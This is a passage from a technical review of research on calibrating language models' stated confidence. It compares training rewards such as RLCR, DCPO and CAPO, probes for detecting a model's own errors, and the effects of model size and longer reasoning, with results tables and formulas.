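| AIME 2025 | 28.3 / 24.1 / 28.3% | 0.59 / 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.62 / 0.95 |
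| LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0 / 26.7 / 31.4% | 0.39 / 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.79 / 0.80 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 27.8 / 24.8 / 28.3% | 0.39 / 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.83 / 0.85 |
| HumanEval+ | 94.4 / 93.1 / 94.7% | 0.08 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.82 / 0.91 / 0.91 |

DCPO's ECE averaged 0.128 over five mathematics sets, only slightly lower than RLCR's 0.139. Its main advantages over RLCR were higher accuracy and, in mathematics, better discrimination. The larger Qwen3-14B gave similar results. Its ECE on the AMC 2024 competition was 0.24 under GRPO, 0.13 under RLCR and 0.11 under DCPO. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model at mathematics, solved 36.5% of MATH-500 under DCPO and 28.8% under RLCR. Its average ECE over the five mathematics sets was 0.31 under DCPO and 0.33 under RLCR, but on AIME 2024, where it solved at most 5% of the problems, its ECE was 0.37 under both.

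The cleanest test of the separation removes it and keeps DCPO's other parts. Without the separation, average ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258 and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%. This supports the claim that combined training can work poorly, at least with DCPO's reward.

Wang and colleagues did not find the same advantage over RLCR when they trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO. On their eight mathematics sets, DCPO had slightly lower ECE than RLCR (0.12 versus 0.14), but also lower AUROC (0.78 versus 0.82) and slightly lower accuracy. Starting from CalibSFT raised DCPO's AUROC to 0.85, so separate rewards had not solved the problem CalibSFT addresses.

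### Whether a calibration reward costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLCR improves calibration at the expense of accuracy. Other comparisons between RLVR and RLCR found little or no loss.

| Study and test | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues, three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, eight mathematics sets | 64.2% | 65.3% |
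| Wang and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 52.9% | 59.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics sets, ordinary prompt for RLVR | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics sets, confidence prompt for both | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, AIME 2024, confidence prompt for both | 40.0% | 32.8% |

Much of the accuracy loss that Ma and colleagues report depends on the prompt. Asking the RLVR model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy by 3 points, to within a point of RLCR's. With that prompt, RLCR was more accurate than RLVR on MATH-500 and both AMC competitions, and less accurate only on AIME. The 7-point loss on AIME 2024 was measured on 30 problems with four attempts each, so it amounts to about nine of 120 answers.

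The prompt cannot be the only cause, because DCPO also prompts the model for its confidence and reached 60.8%. RLCR also solved fewer programming problems than GRPO, and with Qwen3-14B it was less accurate on all five mathematics sets. Tan and colleagues found losses of 1 or 2 points on DeepMath-103K, and Lee and Lee found small losses on several AIME tests.

Wang and colleagues provide the closest comparison, since they also trained Qwen3-8B on problems from the DeepScaleR collection. Over 32 attempts at each AIME problem, RLCR was 6.6 points more accurate than RLVR on AIME 2024 and within half a point of it on AIME 2025 and 2026. Their set-up differed from Ma and colleagues' in allowing 8,192 tokens per answer instead of 3,000 and in using dynamic sampling, and either difference might matter. A loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the training set-up and is not an inevitable result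 of rewarding calibration.

### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

The way GRPO scales rewards can also affect calibration. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare how three algorithms use the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups where it is zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

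Dividing by the standard deviation can change more than the size of an update. Bereket and Leskovec, whose gene experiments produced badly calibrated forecasts under standard GRPO, also ran a simulation with known true probabilities. They assigned 10,000 yes-or-no questions to 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model output a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, with the log score as its reward.

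After training with standard GRPO, the model predicted 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above it, with an ECE of 0.24. Without the division, ECE was 0.002. Both versions were 75% accurate when the researchers counted any probability above 0.5 as a "yes", so accuracy alone would not have revealed the miscalibration.

The cause is a feedback loop, because the division gives too much weight to the outcome that the forecasts already favour. If the true rate is p and the forecasts cluster around q, the effective target is:

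$$\tilde{p} = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

If the true rate is 0.7 and forecasts are around 0.7, the target is about 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to about 0.93, and it continues towards 1. The same formula applies to a Brier reward. Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to events with more than two outcomes, where the division can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. In their experiments with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the model's top choice was right.

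In a reasoning problem, each answer in a group has its own outcome, so any one result barely affects the standard deviation when the group is very large. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the update for the whole problem without changing the best confidence.

In small groups, by contrast, dividing by the standard deviation can push the model towards too little confidence. For a problem with p = 0.05, groups of eight, and RLCR confidences split evenly between 0.05 and 0.15, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.01 if all eight answers are wrong and about 0.07 if one is right. Dividing therefore gives the confidence signal about seven times as much weight in all-wrong groups as in groups with one right answer. This is a calculation from the formulas, and none of these studies tested it on reasoning problems.

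Leaving out the division seems to help with language models' stated uncertainty more generally. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), this change raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 0.06 on average. The scores measure how faithfully a model expresses its own uncertainty, not how often it is right.

The division cannot explain all the overconfidence that remains after calibration training. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left it out, and their models were still overconfident on hard questions.

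### CAPO and the ranking of answers

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPO, a method that changes how GRPO learns to rank answers to the same question. CAPO measures confidence by perplexity rather than by the confidence the model states. Perplexity is low when the model assigns its own text a high probability.

Two Qwen2.5-Math models were trained for correctness using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. As their accuracy rose, their within-question AUROC fell, meaning that the probabilities they assigned to answers became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Without the division, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average. Summed over the group, the update is equivalent to pushing each pair of right and wrong answers apart by the same amount, whether or not the model already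 ranks the pair correctly.

CAPO gives misranked pairs more weight. Let t be the right answer's average log-probability per token minus the wrong answer's. CAPO minimises:

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{-t/\tau}\bigr)$$

The constant τ is 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so a pair with t = −0.5 gets about 2.7 times the weight of a pair with t = 0.5. CAPO also ignores right answers to which the original model assigns a very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses. It ignores wrong answers to which that model assigns a very high probability as well, since they may contain only a small mistake.

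On AIME 2025, replacing GRPO with CAPO raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.78 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.54 to 0.79 for the 7-billion-parameter model, with similar or higher accuracy. The filter for lucky guesses and small slips, used without the new weighting, did not improve AUROC.

GRPO and CAPO get the same right-or-wrong marks from the checker, so the poor ranking under GRPO was not a fixed limit of these models. But CAPO changes the objective by making an answer's weight depend on the model's confidence in it. Perplexity is not a probability of being right, so Wang and colleagues report no ECE for it. A model trained this way would still need to learn to turn its better ranking into an accurate stated confidence.

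## Tests of whether models can recognise their own errors

To test whether a model has information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out, researchers usually train a probe on the model's internal activations, or add a new output to the model, to predict whether an answer is right. If this predictor detects errors that stated confidence misses, the model has information that it isn't expressing. Xi and colleagues' probe detected such errors on factual questions, as did Damani and colleagues' classifiers on mathematics.

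If no predictor can detect a model's errors, the model may lack the capacity to recognise them. A probe may also fail because it uses the wrong layer or is too simple to decode information that is there. A probe that succeeds may have learned only which problems are hard. That justifies low confidence in every attempt at a hard problem, but recognising errors requires distinguishing wrong attempts from correct ones at the same problem.

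### Hard problems and wrong answers

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two abilities by splitting pooled AUROC into a within-problem part and a between-problem part. If a fraction λ of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer come from the same problem, then:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

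Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems and gets eight right on the first and two right on the second. A signal that scores each attempt by its problem's success rate contains no information about individual attempts. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, 32 come from the same problem and tie. The signal ranks 64 of the other 68 correctly. With each tie counted as half, its pooled AUROC is (64 + 16) / 100 = 0.80, although its within-problem AUROC is only 0.5.

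When a study uses one attempt per problem, λ is zero and difficulty alone can produce a high score. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used one attempt per problem and reports an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that reads a model's activations after four tokens of reasoning. Bulut closely reconstructed the test with 128 mathematics problems and 256 attempts at each by a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, the same probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.496. It did no better than chance within problems at any of ten points up to 512 tokens.

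Problem difficulty was a better predictor than the probe. When Bulut scored each attempt by the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem, the pooled AUROC was 0.981.

The model's activations did contain some information about individual attempts. Bulut trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average activation, and its within-problem AUROC reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. However, the signal was concentrated in three problems on which failures were rare. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the probe may have detected a habit of answering without reasoning.

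Errors may be easier to detect later in an attempt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that reuse the same layers several times, using a probe to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model stated it. The probe scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and features of the question. But in 78% of a second set of 237 pairs, the right answer came later than the wrong one. The probe may therefore have detected how soon the model would answer rather than whether it had made a mistake.

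### Problems the model never solves

Within-problem AUROC cannot be calculated for a problem the model never solves, because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. The model solved each of Bulut's 128 problems at least once. The 22 problems in the within-problem test accounted for 94% of all failures, and the rest were too few for the model to have failed all 256 attempts at any other problem. The model solved those 22 problems in roughly 60% of its attempts, so the result mainly concerns problems of moderate difficulty.

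To be calibrated on a problem it rarely solves, a model only needs to recognise that the problem is hard. If a model solves a problem with probability p and states p as its confidence on every attempt, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). Knowing exactly which attempts were right would lower that score to zero, a gain of 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.02 at p = 0.02. Stating 0.6 when p = 0.02 adds (0.6 − 0.02)², or about 0.34, to the expected score. On the hardest problems, nearly all the loss from overconfidence therefore comes from failing to recognise or report the difficulty. Checking individual answers still matters for finding the rare correct solution.

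Models have some information about a problem's difficulty before they start answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes on activations recorded before the first word of an answer predicted success better than the question's length and vocabulary did. However, the predictions got steadily worse as OpenAI's GPT-OSS model used more reasoning effort, and more flexible probes did not recover the loss. It was also easier to predict from the activations how hard people found a problem than how often the model solved it. A model's activations before it answers may therefore be a poor guide to what it can solve after long reasoning.

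Visible features of a problem may sometimes be enough to predict whether a model will solve it. Bulut used a problem's human difficulty rating, topic and text statistics, such as length. For Gemma 4 E4B, which solved few additional problems when given a larger token budget, these features perfectly separated solved from unsolved problems in a test of 16 problems. AUROC was only about 0.7 for Ministral 3 3B, which solved many more problems when it had more tokens. Adding measurements from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning did not detectably improve predictions across the two models, although the test was too small to rule out a moderate improvement.

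### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A model can also learn to estimate its chance of success directly. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained 10 open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, where accuracy is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. The models made each prediction before answering, so they had to judge the question without an answer to check.

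Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with accuracy at only 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on test questions from categories absent from the training data. The method also differed, as the trained models gave their predictions through a probe instead of writing a number.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option. For a question with M options, to which the model gives probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$, it is:

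$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_j \log \pi_j}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, its consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not, but its consistency is the same either way.

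On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

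The likely reason is that the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical and scientific tests covered new topics. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and science, the models' predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy. The less an individual question resembled the training data, the closer the predictions were to consistency.

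A model can learn from its training record that it often fails at a certain kind of question, much as an outside observer could, but this knowledge does not transfer well to other kinds of question. Consistency transfers because a model can estimate it for any question, and the models learned to use it earlier in training. Calibration training may work similarly, which would help explain why its gains in AUROC are often smaller on unfamiliar tasks. But Yax and colleagues used small models and questions that required no written reasoning, so their result may not extend to mathematics, where a model can check its steps.

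### Errors that a model makes every time

Agreement between a model's answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, its attempts agree as closely as they do on a question it always gets right, so a confidence based only on agreement must be the same for both. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with complete consistency and gets 90 right. The best single confidence is 0.9, which is perfectly calibrated across all 100 questions but 0.9 too high on each of the ten it always gets wrong.

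Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well several methods detect self-consistent errors, which they defined as errors where the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They tested each method separately on these errors and on an equal number of other errors. The table gives AUROC on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: self-consistent | Llama 3.1 8B: other | Qwen2.5-7B: self-consistent | Qwen2.5-7B: other |
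|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Model's own true-or-false judgement | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Same probe plus a second model's activations | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Agreement did no better than chance on self-consistent errors. The probe did better than the model's own judgement, so the activations contained some information that the model did not express. The probe still missed self-consistent errors more often than other errors, though adding activations from a second model helped. Different kinds of models rarely share such errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Part of the problem therefore seems to be missing knowledge, which a new reward for confidence would not supply.

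Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

A model's stated confidence can distinguish its correct answers from its errors better than agreement between repeated samples does. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three extra samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. All three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. With so few errors, these proportions are very uncertain.

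All this evidence on repeated errors comes from factual questions. On a hard mathematics problem, a model may reach a different wrong answer each time, and the disagreement would then be a useful warning of error. But if it misreads the problem in the same way every time, its answers will agree even though they are wrong.

### Probes that follow the model's own judgement

A probe may detect whether a model judges its answer to be right rather than whether the answer is right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested this with four models on mathematics and film trivia. For each question, Lu selected one right and one wrong answer from the same model, which controls for the question's difficulty. The model then judged whether each answer was correct, and Lu kept the pairs where both judgements were confident.

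The most informative cases are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe that detects correctness should score the rejected right answers higher, while one that follows the model's opinion should score the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu trained a probe on correctness labels alone and tested it on the subject left out of training. In all eight tests, the probe tended to score endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones, with a probability of 0.57 to 0.87 for a random pair.

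Lu also estimated separate directions in the activations for correctness and for the model's judgement. On new questions from the same subject, the correctness direction ranked cases where correctness and judgement conflicted better than chance only for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics. In the other seven tests its AUROC was between 0.22 and 0.48, so these probes would be of little use for detecting the confident errors that matter most for calibration.

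The test is deliberately hard because it includes only cases in which the model's judgement was wrong. The probes were also simple differences between average activations, so a stronger classifier might find more information about correctness. The result for Llama 3.1 8B shows that this information can exist separately from the model's judgement, at least in mathematics.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (*The Knowing-Saying Gap*, 2026) found a clearer case of models failing to report errors that they encode internally. They inserted errors into chains of arithmetic by changing an earlier result, for example by adding 1 or multiplying it by 10, and compared each altered chain with the correct version of the same problem. Probes on five model variants detected the altered chains with AUROCs above 0.98, and scored above 0.91 on types of error the probes had not been trained on.

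The models' written answers showed almost no sign of this information. None of the four variants without extended reasoning hedged in any of its 258 answers. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the models used two extreme values, and high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as low-confidence ones.

The same probes did not predict whether the inserted error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The models may still have contained this information, because Goel and colleagues had trained the probes to detect inserted errors, not to predict wrong answers. An inserted error may also be easier to detect than a mistake that follows from the model's own misunderstanding. The experiment shows that a model can contain evidence of an error without lowering its stated confidence, but it does not measure how often this happens with the model's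 own errors.

### Changing how a model expresses confidence

If the fault is in how models express confidence, changing the parts that produce that confidence should improve calibration. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for these parts in two 3-billion-parameter models. Each model answered a factual question and then gave a confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, kept the rest of the text, and measured the change in the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. They then traced the components that had raised confidence, using cases where the replacement sharply reduced it.

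A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, had a large effect in both models. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted ten of them while the model stated its confidence. They either replaced the components' activations with fixed averages or shifted the activations in a fixed direction, which is called steering.

| Model and change, PopQA questions | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged | 0.492 | 0.430 |
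| Qwen2.5-3B, moderate steering | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, moderate steering | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed averages | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Accuracy did not change because the models had already given their answers. Much of their overconfidence therefore came from how they stated confidence. But each intervention applied the same adjustment to every question, so much of the gain could come from lowering confidence overall. For Llama, fixed averages gave the lowest ECE but a worse Brier score than moderate steering. By Murphy's decomposition, this suggests that the fixed averages made stated confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on mathematics.

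*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, examined a different kind of confidence, the probability a model assigns to the token containing its final decision. The researchers sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models on everyday reasoning and content moderation. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99. Ordinary RLVR could not select answers with more moderate confidence because the models rarely produced any.

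To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported the opposite decision. The model changed its decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token usually also had a probability close to 1. The token therefore reflects the reasoning's conclusion and carries almost no information about whether that conclusion is right. Such information could still exist elsewhere in the activations or in the reasoning itself.

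The proposed remedy adds a separate training target for the decision token. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the answer was right, and an equal probability for every option if it was wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B on CommonsenseQA, this gave an ECE of 0.16, compared with 0.24 under GRPO, while accuracy stayed at about 74%. Training the token directly can therefore make it carry more information about confidence.

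This target builds in some overconfidence, however. If a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the average target for the chosen option among K options is:

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

With five options and p = 0.2, the target is 0.36. The excess over p grows as questions get harder, so this formula would not give accurate probabilities on hard problems even if training worked perfectly. Yaldiz and colleagues chose the equal split partly to stop the model from switching away from the option its reasoning supported.

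### A separate judge on hard problems

A stronger model can show how much evidence of an error is visible in a finished solution. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 26-billion-parameter judge to grade mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and gave a probability that the final answer was right. They then used this probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B.

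When exactly one of eight attempts at a problem was right, the judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Differences in problem difficulty cannot explain this, because each comparison was between attempts at the same problem. Finished solutions to hard problems therefore contain usable evidence of error, but the judge was much larger than Qwen3-1.7B, so the result does not show what Qwen3-1.7B could recognise by itself.

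Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the small model on the 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. It had never solved 823 of these, though it might solve some of them with more attempts. They do not give separate results for the 823. The judge found no error in 9.6% of failed solutions across the whole hard set.

One study checked whether the errors a judge had found were real by restarting 800 failed solutions from just before and just after the step the judge had marked as the first mistake. A small model succeeded in 13.3% of the restarts from before the marked step and 6.9% of those from after it. With randomly chosen steps, the two rates were almost the same.

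The judge's probabilities were less reliable than its ranking.

| Training problems | Judge's average probability | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 4 to 6 points below accuracy | 0.074 | 0.956 |
| Problems the small model mostly failed | 0.28, against an accuracy of 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

On the hard set, the judge still separated right answers from wrong ones well, but it was overconfident by 11 points. AUROC may have fallen partly because the easier problems, which had made the pooled comparison easier, were removed.

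Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to the judge's calibration. They had converted its raw score s into a probability with a two-parameter formula, called Platt scaling:

$$r = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\bigr)$$

Here logit(s) is the logarithm of the odds s/(1 − s), and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. They chose a and b using 1,024 answers of mixed difficulty from other models, of which 36% were right, and then kept both values fixed. On the hard set, only 17% of answers were right. If nothing else had changed, Bayes' rule would require multiplying the judge's odds by about 0.36, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.27. A difference in the share of right answers could also explain the slight underconfidence on the full set, where the small model did much better.

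They propose refitting a and b on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they have not yet tested this. Similar corrections in other subjects had mixed results. With 100 labelled answers to programming problems, ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.090, but on GPQA's science questions it fell only from 0.088 to 0.075.

A hundred answers should be enough to correct much of an 11-point error in average confidence, since at 17% accuracy the standard error of the estimated accuracy would be about 4 points. The correction would leave AUROC unchanged, because Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the order of the scores. Developers would also need to know which problems belonged to the hard set. Agnihotri and Kapoor identified those problems by checking eight attempts at each against the correct answer, which a user with a new problem cannot do.

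## Experiments that change the model's reasoning ability

Researchers can keep the reward the same and change how well the model solves problems. They can use a larger model, let it reason for longer, give it a search engine or train it to imitate a better-informed teacher. If limited capacity causes overconfidence on hard problems, these changes should reduce that overconfidence. But they also make a fixed set of questions easier for the model, and that alone improves most measures of calibration.

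### How higher accuracy lowers calibration error

Suppose a model's stated confidence is 0.95 for every answer, and it remains 0.95 after the developers raise the model's accuracy on a benchmark from 20% to 60%.

| Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

ECE and the Brier score fall by about half, although the model has learned nothing about which of its answers are wrong.

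*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in released reasoning models. Across five question sets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model's confidence followed its accuracy, the correlation would be close to zero.

AUROC reveals the problem in the table, but it can also shift when a model's ability changes. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 on each of 100 easier problems and 0.7 on each of 100 harder ones. If it solves 40 of the easier problems and none of the harder ones, its AUROC is 0.81. If a stronger version gives the same confidences but solves 90 of the easier problems and 60 of the harder ones, AUROC falls to 0.70.

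Researchers can avoid much of this by comparing models on questions where their accuracy is nearly equal. A stricter method matches problems by each model's own success probability. For example, researchers could collect one set of problems that the small model solves in about 20% of its attempts and another set that the large model solves in about 20% of its attempts. On new attempts, the right average confidence is then about 0.2 for both models, even though the large model's problems are harder.

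### Larger models with the same calibration reward

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reported that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. The paper measured the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, not their written statements of confidence.

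More recent studies apply the same calibration reward to models of different sizes. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with RLCR on the same mathematics problems.

| Question set | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 14B | ECE, 8B | ECE, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 92.6% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0% | 71.7% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| AMC 2024 | 60.5% | 63.3% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.8% | 38.3% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
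| AIME 2025 | 24.1% | 33.3% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Average | 56.5% | 59.8% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The larger model was about 3 points more accurate on average, but its average ECE was the same. On AMC 2023, it had the lower ECE despite being less accurate, so the improvement cannot be explained by the questions being easier for it. On AIME 2025, the result was the opposite. Each competition has few questions, so the individual differences may be due to chance. DCPO, which trains reasoning and confidence with separate rewards, gave a similar result. Average accuracy rose from 60.8% for the 8B model to 64.5% for the 14B model, while average ECE was 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. Ma and colleagues report AUROC only for the 8B model, so it is unclear whether the 14B model's confidence better separated its correct answers from its errors.

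*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that a reward based on the absolute error of stated confidence greatly reduced ECE in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-32B, while ordinary RLVR either reduced it slightly or increased it.

*CALIBER* compares its method with other calibration rewards on models of 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The method had the lowest ECE on all four question sets for the smaller model and on three of four for the larger one. Its AUROC was the highest, or tied for the highest, on two sets for the smaller model, and within 0.014 of the best competing method on every set for the larger model. Calibration rewards therefore work at both sizes, but comparing methods reveals little about whether the larger model is better than the smaller one at predicting its own errors.

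Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, provide AUROC figures for two sizes of Qwen3. They measure confidence by how closely a model's sampled answers agree in meaning. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let a be the share of the other answers in the group that agree with it. The reward is:

$$R = z + \lambda\,\bigl[z\,a + (1-z)(1-a)\bigr]$$

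A right answer earns more if the other samples agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more if they don't. The reward therefore discourages a model from repeating the same error across samples, which can't be detected by checking whether the samples agree. The term in brackets does not by itself reward changing a wrong answer to a right one, so the weight λ increases during training.

After this training, average AUROC rose from 0.759 to 0.827 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.802 to 0.831 for Qwen3-32B. The larger model's advantage almost disappeared, which suggests that the smaller model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones was not determined by its size. However, Yu and colleagues used different reward weights for the two models, and the training changed the answers as well as the confidence in them. Their main tests also use factual questions, not hard mathematics.

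### Studies in which longer reasoning improved calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning versions of the same models. Each model chose one of ten confidence categories, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to the last digit, probably because of a copying error, so there may be fewer than 36 separate comparisons.

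Reasoning changes accuracy little on factual questions, which makes the calibration comparison fairer. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B was right 71.8% of the time, and a reasoning model built from it was right 72.7% of the time. ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.042 with long reasoning, while AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782. For the GLM-4 pair, accuracy was again within a point, ECE fell from 0.084 to 0.029, and AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.777. Reasoning models also responded better to difficulty than chat models on LifeEval, but those two groups differed in many ways besides reasoning.

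The two models in each pair were trained differently, so Yoon and colleagues also edited the reasoning of a single model. They removed one element at a time from the Qwen reasoning model's text, mostly using GPT-4.1, and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. The table gives results for TriviaQA.

| Reasoning shown to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
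| Without the part about its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives that the model had considered and rejected raised ECE the most, more than removing explicit reasoning about its confidence. Removing phrases such as "I think" made the model more overconfident, which worsened ECE, but improved its ranking of answers, as measured by AUROC. High confidence is reasonable when the signs of doubt have been deleted from the reasoning. The test therefore shows that the model used those signs, but it is weaker evidence that searching longer would find more errors.

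In another test, adding three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning to the prompt improved the calibration of models that do not normally reason this way. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B's ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and its AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784, while its accuracy stayed at 70.9%. Since neither the model's weights nor its accuracy changed, this is some of the best evidence that reasoning itself can improve calibration.

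The gains were less impressive on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. On its mathematics questions, the Qwen reasoning model was 10.7 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B and its ECE was 0.115 lower, so greater accuracy could explain nearly all of the improvement in calibration. On the other subjects, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 40.1% and ECE fell from 0.431 to 0.245. The reasoning model was less confident overall, but its confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising only from 0.522 to 0.537.

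### Studies in which longer reasoning increased overconfidence

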